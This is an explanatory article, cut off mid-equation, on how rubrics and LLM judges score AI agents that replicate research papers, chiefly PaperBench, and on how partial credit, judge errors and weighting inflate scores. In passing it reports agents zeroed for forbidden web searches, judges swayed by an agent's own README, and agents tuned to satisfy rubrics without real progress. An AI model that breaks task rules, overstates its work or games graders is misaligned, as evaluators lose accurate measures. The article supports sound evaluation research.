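# Partial-credit rubrics and LLM judges in grading AI research agents, and when they inflate subtask scores

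## How AI research agents are graded

An AI research agent is a program in which a large language model does research with little human help. The model runs commands, writes and edits files, browses the web and reads the output of its own experiments. Developers often test such agents by having them replicate published research. The agent reads a paper, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. Graders can then compare the agent's work with the paper, a reference that original research lacks.

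There are two main ways to grade the attempt. An *outcome check* tests only the end result, for instance whether the code runs and reproduces the number in the paper, and gives a pass or a fail. A *rubric* is a list or tree of written criteria. A grader decides whether the submission meets each one and adds up the points, so an unfinished replication can still earn *partial credit*. A language model that makes these decisions in place of a person is an *LLM judge*.

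Fixed rules and LLM judges are both widely used for grading. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) sorted eleven systems for reproducing research, including their own, by grading method. Four use fixed rules that a program can apply, six use an LLM judge and one uses both. All four machine learning systems on the list use an LLM judge, one of them alongside fixed rules. The fixed-rule group includes CORE-Bench, where the agent gets the original authors' code and only has to rerun it.

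An agent's own account of its success is a poor substitute for a rubric or an LLM judge. *RECLAIM* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. Each run ends with the agent's report of what it ran, what it measured and its conclusion about whether the result reproduced. An auditor then grades that report as another claim to be checked.

Under an outcome check, an empty folder and a nearly complete replication that crashed because of one missing software package both score zero. A rubric can give the replication a higher score, but it may also reward work that looks like progress without bringing the agent closer to a working result.

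### The PaperBench task

OpenAI released PaperBench, a rubric benchmark, in April 2025 (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning had selected for a talk or a "spotlight". The researchers excluded papers that needed several machines, a closed commercial model or new data from human participants. They then approached 42 authors, 20 of whom agreed to help write a rubric for their own paper.

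The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the original authors clarify vague points in the text, but it does not see the rubric. It may search the web, but not for the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and set the score to zero in 10 of 646 runs. In the main experiment, each agent had up to 12 hours and one GPU to produce a code repository with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that regenerates all its results. The agents' instructions explain that they can earn partial credit, that a faulty part loses only its own points, and that results need to match the paper's general trends within a reasonable margin.

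When the agent stops, the graders copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there. This reproduction run separates numbers that the code can regenerate from numbers that the agent typed into a file beforehand. Starace and colleagues capped the run at 12 hours, but the agents' scripts finished in 5.5 minutes on average. That is very little time for the experiments in a machine learning paper, so most scripts probably attempted only a small part of the work.

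### The rubric tree

A PaperBench rubric starts with a broad statement, such as that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced, and splits it into progressively narrower requirements. The grader directly judges the narrowest ones, called *leaf criteria*. The rubric writers kept splitting until they thought an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 leaves in total, and each leaf is one of three types.

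Starace and colleagues explain the three leaf types to the agents with a toy paper, whose only finding is that the word "strawberry" contains three r's. A *Code Development* leaf is met if the source code contains a correct script for counting the letter. An *Execution* leaf is met if `reproduce.sh` ran that script successfully. A *Result Match* leaf is met if the run's output file gives the answer three. An agent that writes a correct script but forgets to call it from `reproduce.sh` gets only the first point. If `reproduce.sh` is missing, every Execution and Result Match leaf scores zero.

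Real leaves are wordier but differ in the same way. One Result Match leaf requires the recorded accuracy scores to show that removing a certain component makes a forecasting method worse on average, for every model, dataset and fine-tuning setup. A related Execution leaf requires only that the evaluation without the component has run on all those configurations and that someone can find the scores, so it is met even if the method does better without the component.

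Starace and colleagues point out that Result Match leaves alone would have been enough, since matching a paper's results replicates it by definition. They added the other two leaf types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. A rubric made only of Code Development leaves would also work in principle, since correct code produces the right results when it runs, but in practice nobody can fully establish that code is correct by reading it.

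The rubrics contain 3,674 Code Development leaves, 4,076 Execution leaves and 566 Result Match leaves. Result Match leaves are about 7% of the total, but their share of the points can differ because the rubric writers weighted each item in the tree by its importance relative to its neighbours. Every paper counts equally in the headline average, even though one rubric, for a paper on training neural networks to solve physics equations, has 1,963 leaves and another rubric has 69.

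The verdict on a leaf is 1 or 0. Each item higher up gets the weighted average of the items directly beneath it:

score of an item = (sum of weight × score over its children) / (sum of the children's weights)

The score at the top is the submission's Replication Score. Take an invented rubric with three branches and six leaves:

| Branch and its weight | Leaf | Weight within branch | Verdict | Share of final score |
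|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method written (2) | Model architecture is correct | 2 | met | 25% |
| | Training objective is correct | 1 | met | 12.5% |
| | Data preparation is correct | 1 | unmet | 12.5% |
| Experiment run (1) | Training has completed | 1 | met | 12.5% |
| | Test accuracy is on record | 1 | unmet | 12.5% |
| Result matches (1) | New method beats the old one | 1 | unmet | 25% |

The first branch scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75, the second (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 and the third 0. The whole submission scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.5, or 50%. The last column shows each leaf's share of the final score, which is the product of the shares at each level of the tree down to that leaf. The three leaves the submission meets also add up to 50%. The submission would fail an outcome check on the paper's finding that the new method beats the old one.

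### The judge

Starace and colleagues first tried human graders, who needed tens of hours per paper. An average rubric has 416 leaves, and grading them at five minutes each would take about 35 hours. Even at 12 hours per submission, the figure the team used to estimate costs, the main experiment (six models, 20 papers, three attempts at each) would have needed more than 4,000 hours of expert time. At $100 an hour, 12 hours of human grading costs $1,200 per submission. Their LLM judge, SimpleJudge, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini model, costs about $66 per submission and agrees with human graders on most leaves, but not all.

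SimpleJudge grades each leaf separately. It first discards files of the wrong kind for the leaf's type. If the remaining files fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, the model receives all of them. Otherwise, the model ranks the files by relevance to the criterion from a list of their names, and the program adds files in that order until the window is full. The paper's main text instead gives the cut-off as the ten most relevant files.

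The model then receives the paper, the addendum, the criterion being graded, the neighbouring criteria for context, and the selected files. It has to describe a correct solution, compare the files with that description, and give a score of 1 or 0 with its reasons. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score and a short explanation from the answer.

What the judge can see depends on the type of leaf:

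- For Code Development it gets the documentation, the source code and `reproduce.sh`.
- For Execution it gets the same files and the log of the reproduction run.
- For Result Match it gets the documentation, `reproduce.sh`, the log and the files that the run created or changed, but no source code.

These choices can raise or lower a score. The documentation includes the agent's own README, so for every type of leaf the judge reads the agent's description of its work as well as the work itself. For a Result Match leaf, it gets a number without the code that produced it. However, the judge is also told that it has received every file and should treat anything missing as a failure. When a large repository overflows the context window, some files are left out, and the agent can lose a point it earned because a relevant file had an unhelpful name.

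An agent's score also depends on the judge, which can give the same submission slightly different scores on two gradings. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a reimplementation in a UK government collection of evaluations, runs the agent and scores its submission in two separate tasks, and its maintainers tell users to keep the same judge model when they compare agents.

### What inflation means

*Inflation* is the amount by which a score exceeds the score the same work would get under a stricter standard, so it depends on which standard is chosen. The invented submission above, which scored 50%, has 50 points of inflation compared with an outcome check on the main finding, but may have none compared with a careful human grader's score on the same rubric.

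Inflation can arise in three ways. First, a criterion may demand too little. "Training has completed" is true of a run that trained for one minute on a hundred examples, so even a faultless judge would award the 12.5 points. Second, the judge may wrongly decide that a submission meets a sound criterion. If the judge accepted a sentence in the README as proof that the test accuracy was on record, the invented submission's score would rise to 62.5%. Third, even when the criteria are demanding and the verdicts are correct, a weighted average can hide a failure by letting good code make up for a missing result.

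Depending on the cause, fixing inflated subtask scores means rewriting the criteria, checking or replacing the judge, or changing the arithmetic. In practice, problems with the criteria and problems with the judge are hard to separate. If a judge passes code with a bug that appears only when the code runs, the fault could lie with the judge for missing the bug or with the rubric for requiring it to be found by reading.

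The effect of the scoring arithmetic is the easiest to isolate. In *PaperBenchX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) extended the replication task to fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, with 93 tasks, and reran every submission from scratch before grading it. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, had an average rubric score of 59.08%, but it fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%), where full reproduction meant a rubric score above 90%. Both figures come from the same submissions, criteria and verdicts, so the 45-point difference is due entirely to replacing an average with a pass mark. However, the pass mark is based on the same rubric scores, so it isn't a separate test of the outcome, and it treats a submission at 89% like one at zero. The 13.98% is the relevant figure for someone who needs finished reproductions, but it is more misleading than the average as a measure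 of how far the agents get.

In the definition, "same work" matters as much as the standard. In August 2026 Qwen, which develops a family of open models, listed a PaperBench score of 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max. The best agent in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 21.0%. According to a footnote in the model card, the newer score comes from Code-Dev, a cheaper variant of PaperBench that skips the reproduction run and grades only the Code Development leaves, and the judge was Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini. The 93.0 is therefore a *subtask score*, which covers one part of the work, and the 21.0% is an *end-to-end score*, which covers the task from the paper to the final result. The difference between them doesn't measure inflation, since the two agents submitted different work. Measuring how much the 93.0 overstates Qwen3.8-Max's performance would require running those same submissions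 on a fresh machine and grading the remaining leaves.

A rubric and an LLM judge can give an agent more credit than a stricter check of the same work would. Anyone grading an agent, or deciding whether to believe a published score, needs to know how large the difference is, where it comes from, and how often the stricter check is the one that is wrong.

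## Deciding what evidence earns a point

A rubric writer has to decide how much evidence is enough for each criterion. A file with the right name is weak evidence that an agent has replicated an experiment, output that agrees with the paper is strong evidence, and code that looks right or code that has run falls in between.

Take an invented paper about label smoothing, a technique that trains an image classifier on softened labels ("90% cat" instead of "100% cat"). The paper finds that smoothing raises test accuracy. A rubric could cover this one experiment with any of four criteria:

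| Level of evidence | Criterion | A submission that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| A file exists | The repository contains a script for the label-smoothing experiment. | `smoothing.py` holds an empty function and a comment about what it will do. |
| Code appears to implement the method | The code trains one model on softened labels and an otherwise identical model on ordinary labels. | The code is right, but `reproduce.sh` looks for the data in a folder that exists only on the agent's machine, and crashes. |
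| The code ran | `reproduce.sh` trained both models and recorded their test accuracy. | Each model trained for a minute, and both do no better than guessing. |
| The output matches the result | The recorded accuracies show that the model with softened labels does better. | The model with softened labels reaches 94% and the other 93%. |

PaperBench's Code Development, Execution and Result Match leaves correspond to the last three rows. No leaf type gives credit just because a file exists, but a loosely worded Code Development leaf can come close. Two Code Development leaves from the rubric that Starace and colleagues wrote for a reinforcement learning paper show how much the level of detail varies. One requires only that the implementation consist of two named components. The other requires sorting a reward into 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down.

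Even the precise version maps a reward of exactly 1 to bin 32, but 32 bins numbered from zero end at 31. Code that implements the leaf as written could therefore crash on the highest reward, and a judge that only read the code would still be right to award the point.

A yes-or-no grade on a piece of code also does not show how the code departs from the paper. *SA-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks, including PaperBench, for not systematically classifying such deviations. Classifying them would help explain why a replication failed, but it would still provide no evidence that the code works.

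The choice of level can also change which agent looks better. *PaperRepro* (2026) compares agents that assess whether social science papers can be reproduced, using three increasingly strict measures: applicability, executability and accuracy. AutoGPT led CORE-Agent by 14 points on applicability (63.4% to 49.1%) and by 8 on executability, but trailed it on accuracy by two tasks out of 112, which is practically a tie.

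### Scores at each level

PaperBench scores fall steeply from one leaf type to the next. The figures below are percentages of the available credit for each type. The "iterative" rows use a different scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), which stops the model from finishing early and tells it to take one step at a time.

| Who did the work | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
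|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, iterative | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, iterative, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The two 12-hour rows for o1 show how partial credit can overstate an improvement in the ability to replicate research. The iterative scaffold raised the model's overall score from 13.2% to 24.4%, but the gain came from Code Development, where the score more than doubled because o1 wrote much more code that looked right. Execution slipped from 5.7% to 4.5%, a change within the margin of error, and Result Match stayed at zero.

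Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a machine learning PhD or were working on one, and collected three independent attempts at each paper. Only the best attempt at each paper continued past the first week. On the three papers in the table, the best attempts scored 41.4% overall after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. But these people also earned far more credit for writing code than for running it, and even less for matching results.

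So a steep drop isn't unique to AI agents, and a low Result Match score doesn't prove that the points for code were undeserved. Part of the drop probably comes from the task's limits on compute and time. Participants had a single GPU, and the 48 hours included time when their machines ran experiments unattended, so someone with correct code could easily have run out of time for the experiments.

However, the human scores don't show that the points for code were deserved. People and agents faced the same rubrics, so if Code Development leaves are too easy, both groups' scores are inflated. The judge is also less accurate on these leaves than on the other two types. Comparing how many Execution and Result Match points accompanied the code points is more informative. For every 10 points on Code Development, the human attempts earned 2.8 on Execution and 1.2 on Result Match, while o1 with the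 iterative scaffold earned 1.0 and 0. This comparison is rough because o1's figures cover all 20 papers and the human figures cover three.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the zeros do not describe current agents. On the extended benchmark PaperBenchX, GPT-6-Astra fully reproduced 13 of 93 tasks. Recent scores on the original PaperBench are harder to find in laboratories' own documents. In its December 2025 system card (a report on safety tests) for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reported that the model scored higher than the company's earlier models on a subset of 10 papers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, no longer included PaperBench among their tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. The leaderboard site LLM Stats lists one PaperBench score, a self-reported 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.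 Readers need to know whether that score covers all three leaf types before comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0%.

### The case for partial credit

Counting only results would keep agents from earning more points for code when nothing more runs. But if a test is so hard that nearly every agent scores at the bottom, its scores can't be used to distinguish weak agents from middling ones. Statisticians call this a floor effect.

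If only Result Match counted, o1 with its standard scaffold would tie with Gemini 2.0 Flash at zero and finish just behind o3-mini, whose 0.4% has a standard error as large as the score. But o1 earned almost four times as much credit for code as either of them and was well ahead on Execution. A results-only score would hide that real difference and rank o1 below o3-mini because of noise.

Newer models still score zero on harder tasks when only complete success counts. *PRBench* (2026) tests agents on reproducing physics papers. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and agents built on the OpenCode scaffold scored much lower. Every agent completed 0% of the tasks end to end, from reading the paper to producing correct numbers. This strict figure can't help someone choose between the agents, but it is all that someone who needs a finished reproduction has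 to know.

A floor also hides progress over time. An agent could go from writing nothing useful to writing nearly everything correctly while its results-only score stayed at zero, and then the score could jump within one model generation. This matters because Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a measure for AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, and those companies would get a late warning if the score rose only once agents could already finish the work.

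Strict checks can also fail good work for reasons that have little to do with research skill, such as a missing software package. Starace and colleagues found that the code the original researchers published for these papers was often incomplete or contained bugs, and they did not expect even that code to earn a perfect score.

These are good reasons to give partial credit, but they depend on the assumption that the early points are steps towards the result. In the o1 comparison, 24 extra points on code brought no extra points on Execution, so the assumption looks doubtful for that agent. A developer can use partial credit to see where an agent stops, but it is weaker evidence of how close the agent is to finishing.

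There is another way off the floor, which is to measure the outcome on a scale instead of as a pass or fail. Several tests in OpenAI's recent suite do this. In one, an agent has to make a small language model train faster:

score = (baseline training time − agent's training time) / baseline training time

The score cannot go below 0 or above 1, and OpenAI puts the best human solution at about 0.72. Another test gives the agent five hours to improve an existing model on a benchmark:

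score = (agent's model − starting model) / (reference model − starting model)

If the starting model gets 20% on the benchmark, the reference model 60% and the agent's model 40%, the agent scores 0.5. It earns nothing for a training script that looks sensible but doesn't improve the model. OpenAI uses an LLM judge in this second test only to catch cheating, such as training on the test questions.

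The same approach can work for replication. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had agents rebuild biological AI models from published papers and measured how much of the published performance they reached. OpenAI reports that a version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% across six tasks, compared with 69% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores are well above zero, and neither depends on anyone's opinion of the code.

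A scale needs a number to measure. A paper with dozens of comparisons across several datasets has no single figure that summarizes it, so Starace and colleagues chose a rubric over a scoring function. A rubric can still award partial credit for an outcome, such as half credit for half of the reported improvement, but PaperBench's leaves are all scored 1 or 0.

### Scores for code alone

PaperBench Code-Dev, the variant that Qwen used, removes the upper two levels of evidence. Agents no longer need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per submission instead of $66. With the iterative scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on this variant.

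Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between o1's scores on Code-Dev and on the full benchmark, which they called weak. Squaring the correlation gives 0.23, so differences in the code-only score account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. They also fitted a line to the data:

full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

For o1's 43.4%, the line gives 24.5%, almost exactly what the model scored. For the 93.0 that Qwen reported for Qwen3.8-Max, it gives 47%. The second prediction deserves little trust, because the line describes an agent whose code hardly ever ran and may not hold for a much stronger one.

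The 0.48 correlation is also less informative than it seems about whether good-looking code works. Code Development leaves are part of the full benchmark, so some correlation is built in. And since o1 earned so little for anything else, its full score on a paper was mostly its code score multiplied by the weight of code in that paper's rubric. Those weights probably vary a lot, since Code Development makes up 126 of 1,963 leaves in one rubric and 872 of 921 in another, and this variation may be largely why the correlation is weak. Testing whether better code leads to better results would require agents that sometimes get results.

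Code-Dev is now the usual test for systems built specifically to turn papers into code. *ReproAgent* (2026) collects the published averages: 45.1 for PaperCoder, 49.2 for AutoP2C, 49.6 for AutoReproduce, 63.2 for Deep-Reproducer, 73.5 for DeepCode and 73.7 for ReproAgent itself, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.2-point gap between the top two means little, because their scores on individual papers differ by much more. DeepCode leads by 9 points on one paper (87.0 to 78.0), and ReproAgent leads by 13 on another (67.8 to 54.4).

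The same comparison overstates the progress by using the wrong baseline. It lists a gain of 53.9 points for ReproAgent over a baseline of 19.8 for Claude with PaperBench's basic scaffold, but 19.8 is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score on the full benchmark, including Execution and Result Match leaves. On Code Development leaves alone, the same agent scored 35.4, so 15.6 points of the reported gain come from comparing a subtask score with an end-to-end score. The remaining gain is 38.3 points, some of which must come from the newer Claude model.

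Other code-only scores differ in less visible ways. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a smaller "lite" set of the papers and gives the baseline agents one hour. The time limit is defensible because o1's score in the original experiments mostly levelled off after the first hour, but the resulting scores still aren't directly comparable with averages over 20 papers.

How an agent works can also affect what its score means. RePro, the agent in *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025), breaks the paper into small verifiable criteria and revises its code against them. This is a sensible method, but it is also close to practising for the exam, because the grader then checks the code against small criteria drawn from the same paper. A higher score is deserved if the grader's criteria capture what makes the code work, but if they capture only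 what a reader can see in the code, it reflects an improvement in satisfying readers.

DeepCode's 73.5 and ReproAgent's 73.7 are both slightly above the 72.4 of the best human attempts, which makes it tempting to say that agents now beat machine learning PhDs at replication. The comparison has several problems:

- The human figure covers three papers and the agents' figures cover 20.
- The people never took the code-only test. They spent their 48 hours on the full task, including running experiments, and the 72.4 is their score on one part of it.
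- They were free to use AI assistants, so theirs is not a score for unaided human work.
- Their code also had to run, and it earned 20.4% on Execution and 8.9% on Result Match. The code-only scores contain no equivalent figures for the agents.

The scores support the claim that systems built for the purpose can write repositories in which an LLM judge finds about as many of the required components as it found in skilled people's work, and far more than in o1's. To show that these systems replicate research better than people do, someone would have to run the code from both on the same papers.

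Running the generated code is feasible. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) tests its own agent against DeepCode, AutoReproduce and PaperCoder on 40 papers published after 2025, with two datasets for each. It measures the performance gap between the generated code and the official code, counting code that won't run as zero performance. Human experts separately rate the same code by reading it.

Code-only scores have also reached 93.0, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. The floor effect was a strong reason to count code in early 2025, when results were near zero and code scores ranged from 5% to 43%. For the strongest current agents, Execution and Result Match leaves are likely to be more informative.

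### Who writes the criteria

The people or models that write a rubric decide how strict it is, and their choices can matter more than the choice of judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tests this on 72 reports about weaknesses in test environments, of which 24 are correct and 48 flawed. Depending on the checks in the rubric, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from about 4% to about 96%. Changing the judge model usually moved the share by only a few percentage points. The reports are much simpler than a research repository, but the experiment shows that a rubric can also be so harsh that it fails nearly all correct work.

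Two research engineers drafted each PaperBench rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the original paper's authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper. Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. They also tried models such as o1, which summarised papers well but struggled to produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. Long model-written rubrics were also hard to review.

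By 2026 models had become better at writing rubrics. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic study of LLM-written rubrics for replicating papers. They turned human-written rubrics into checklists and had two models write new ones in four settings, some with extra support. Then they compared how similar the models' criteria were in meaning to the human ones, and how closely the scores agreed when both rubrics graded the same work. The extra support substantially improved the agreement in scores, which approached the human baseline in the best setting, but it made the criteria only modestly more similar.

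Hong and colleagues also found that LLM-written rubrics were often too fine-grained, leaned towards high scores and adapted poorly to the paper's field. The lean towards high scores is the most direct evidence that a rubric can inflate a score before any judge reads the submission. It may be connected to the excess detail. If a model splits "the training loop is correct" into ten checks for an optimiser, a learning rate, a batch size and so on, it creates ten easy points, and a loop can earn all ten and still be wrong. Good agreement in scores does not rule out inflation, because a rubric can rank submissions in nearly the right order while scoring all of them too high. Such a rubric could still be used to compare two agents, but it would overstate how much either had replicated.

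The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics drift towards surface features such as format and length. It draws on *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared model-written rubrics with human ones. Neither work is about replicating papers, but by inference the equivalent features in a code repository might be documentation, tidy folders and functions with the right names.

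Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, asked what happens when someone improves work to satisfy an LLM-written rubric. Their test uses medical answers, for which doctors had already written rubrics. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 questions and then edited each answer, as lightly as possible, to meet every criterion in an LLM-written rubric. The researchers measured the effect on the expert rubric:

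gain = (expert criteria met after editing − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria unmet before

The gain was 11% with rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and not distinguishable from zero with rubrics by two other models. Editing the answers to *fail* the LLM-written rubrics had a much larger effect, making them fail 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. Skalnes and colleagues found the same pattern with most of the other models they used to write the answers, but not with Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

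If this carries over to research code, an LLM-written rubric would be reasonable for detecting when an agent's work has got worse, but a poor target for improving it. A developer who tuned an agent against one could see its score climb to 100% while its score on an expert's rubric barely rose.

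## Adding up the points with weights, prerequisites and pass marks

Even with sound criteria and correct verdicts, a submission's score depends on how the grader combines the verdicts. Take an invented rubric with ten leaves: six ask for correct code, three ask whether an experiment ran, and one asks whether the result matches the paper. An agent gets five of the six pieces of code right. It completes one experiment, which uses two of those five pieces, and it doesn't match the result. The same ten verdicts can give very different scores:

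| Scoring rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flat average of all leaves | (5 + 1 + 0) / 10 | 60% |
| Average of the three leaf types | (5/6 + 1/3 + 0/1) / 3 | 39% |
| Code counts only if it ran | (2 + 1 + 0) / 10 | 30% |
| Pass mark of 70% on the flat average | 60% is below 70% | fail |
| Every leaf required | 6 of 10 | fail |

Measured against the 30%, the flat average has 30 points of inflation.

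The best rule depends on what the score is for. Someone who needs working experiments should prefer the rule that gives 30%. But that rule can be unfair to the agent. If the first experiment used up all the GPU time, three correct pieces of code earn nothing for a reason unrelated to their quality. Averaging the three types makes a single leaf worth a third of the score. If the result had matched, that average would have risen from 39% to 72%, and the flat average only from 60% to 70%. A developer who wants to know where the agent gets stuck would learn more from the three separate counts than from any of these totals.

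### Why complete success is rare

Requiring every leaf is the harshest rule in the table, and it produces low success rates even for good agents. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, and meeting one makes no difference to its chance of meeting another. It meets two given criteria 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and three 73% of the time. In general:

chance of meeting all criteria = (chance of meeting each one) ^ (number of criteria)

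If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is 0.9^20, or 12%. Its average score is still 90%. To meet all 20 in half of its submissions, it would need to meet each criterion 96.6% of the time.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 416 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
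| 90% | 35% | 12% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 66% |

The last column uses the average number of leaves in a PaperBench rubric. With that many leaves, an agent with a 99% chance of passing each one would almost never earn a perfect score, and a judge's errors compound in the same way.

In practice, failures are rarely independent. If a dataset won't download, the agent loses the points for preparing the data, training on it and reporting the results. The average score doesn't show whether failures cluster like this. In each of these cases, submissions meet 90% of 20 criteria on average:

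| How the failures are distributed | Submissions that meet all 20 |
|---|---|
| One submission in ten meets nothing and the others meet everything | 90% |
| 5% of submissions crash and meet nothing; failures in the rest are independent | 32% |
| All failures are independent | 12% |
| One criterion succeeds 10% of the time and the others about 94%, independently | 3% |
| Every submission misses exactly two criteria | 0% |

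When failures cluster in the same submissions, complete success is more common than if failures were independent, because fewer submissions lose points. A single very hard criterion makes complete success rarer, and in replication that criterion is often the final result. High part scores with few complete successes are therefore to be expected from a capable but imperfect agent, and don't by themselves show that the part scores are inflated. Comparing the rate of complete success with the rate that independent failures would produce is more informative.

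*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of tests for scientific agents, developed at the Allen Institute for AI. In its end-to-end tasks, an agent takes a research idea through experiments to a written report. The best agents completed about 70% of the steps on average, and an experiment has roughly ten steps. Bragg and colleagues calculated that if steps failed independently, these agents would complete about 3% of experiments (0.7^10). The best rate they observed was 5%.

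*Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports later results from a stronger agent on the harder version of these tasks. The agent met 416 of 507 rubric items (82.1%) but met every item on only 4 of the 40 tasks. Each rubric has 8 to 17 scored items, with a mean of 12.7, and a task's score is the plain average of its items. If items failed independently, the agent would be expected to meet every item on about 8% of tasks (0.821^12.7), or roughly three of the 40, which is consistent with the four observed.

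But the failures were not independent. One task, on extracting medication details from clinical text, required two language models that the agent could not use. Several items depended on those models, and the task scored 54%. Some kinds of item were also harder than others. For example, 16 of the 40 tasks lost credit for missing repeated runs or statistical tests. Clustered failures raise the number of complete tasks and uneven difficulty lowers it, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out, but 40 tasks are too few to tell.

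These results also show how an all-items rule can understate progress. On a task about editing facts inside a language model, the Qiushi agent met 13 of 15 items, which the rule counts as a failure. The agent implemented the method, used the required benchmark and took every measurement, but it omitted the repeated independent runs and a meta-analysis. Those omissions weaken the evidence for a scientific claim, but the agent still produced an experiment that someone could repeat.

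The completion rate also rises unevenly as an agent improves. With 12.7 independent items per task, raising the average score from 70% to 82% raises the completion rate from about 1% to 8%, and raising it to 95% would bring the completion rate to 52%. An agent with a completion rate near zero can therefore be close to finishing many tasks or far from finishing any. Ratios between low completion rates can also mislead. Li and colleagues describe their 10% as about 3.3 times the best published rate of roughly 3%, but on 40 tasks the difference is between four completed tasks and one.

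Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EXP-Bench*, show scores falling as they combine conditions. Their benchmark has 461 tasks from 51 machine learning papers. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code, and has to design the experiment, implement it, run it and draw a conclusion. These are the percentages for two models from early 2025, both using the OpenHands scaffold:

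| Measure | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design criteria met | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Implementation components correct | 20.3 | 35.0 |
| Conclusion correct | 21.0 | 13.4 |
| Code runs | 15.0 | 33.2 |
| Implementation correct and code runs | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all fully correct | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All of these, and code runs | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For o3-mini, multiplying the implementation score by the share of code that runs gives 0.203 × 0.150 = 3.0%, almost the same as the observed 2.9%. That suggests its code was about as likely to be right whether or not it ran. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the product is 11.6%, below the observed 14.9%, so code that ran was somewhat more likely to be right than code that didn't. This check is rough because Kon and colleagues ran the code for only some of the tasks.

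The drop from about 20% to 0.5% combines two changes in scoring. The top three rows give credit for partly correct work, while the bottom two give none and require every part to be correct. The 0.5% is only about two of the 420 tasks on which the researchers ran o3-mini's code, so the 0.1-point gap between the two models doesn't show that either is better.

### Leaf counts and weights

In a flat average, each part of the work counts in proportion to its number of leaves. That number may depend on how finely the rubric writer split a requirement or how many configurations the paper tested, and neither has much to do with importance.

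PaperBench's rubrics show how large the effect could be. In the rubric for the paper on physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are Execution, 126 are Code Development and 22 are Result Match. Under a flat average, an agent that wrote all the code correctly but never ran it would score 6% on this paper, while an agent that matched none of the results could still score 99%. In the rubric for a paper on predicting what language models forget, nearly all the leaves are Code Development, so correct but unrun code would score 95% there.

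One paper can also distort the totals. The physics paper supplies 45% of the Execution leaves in PaperBench. Without it, there would be 2,261 Execution leaves and 3,548 code leaves, so Execution would no longer be the most common leaf type.

PaperBench avoids much of this problem by weighting each item only relative to its siblings, the items under the same parent. If two branches have equal weight, each counts for half the score, even if one has two leaves and the other has 1,815. Assuming equal weights within each branch, a leaf in the small branch is then worth 25% of the score and a leaf in the large one about 0.03%.

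This protection works only if the writer groups the small leaves under their own parent. Suppose a branch has two leaves of equal weight, "the model was trained" and "the result matches", so the result is worth half the branch. The writer then splits the training leaf into ten smaller ones. The result is still worth half if those ten sit under a single "training" parent, but only one eleventh (9%) if all eleven leaves sit side by side with equal weight. The excessive detail that Hong and colleagues found in LLM-written rubrics could therefore shift points away from results unintentionally.

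Starace and colleagues set the weights by importance, not by how hard each item is to implement, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that half the work is done.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how PaperBench's weights divide the points. Take Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for code and overall. Let *w* be the share of the points that goes to code, and *m* the model's average on everything else, which must lie between its 0.7% on Result Match and its 1.8% on Execution:

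21.0 = 35.4*w* + *m*(1 − *w*)

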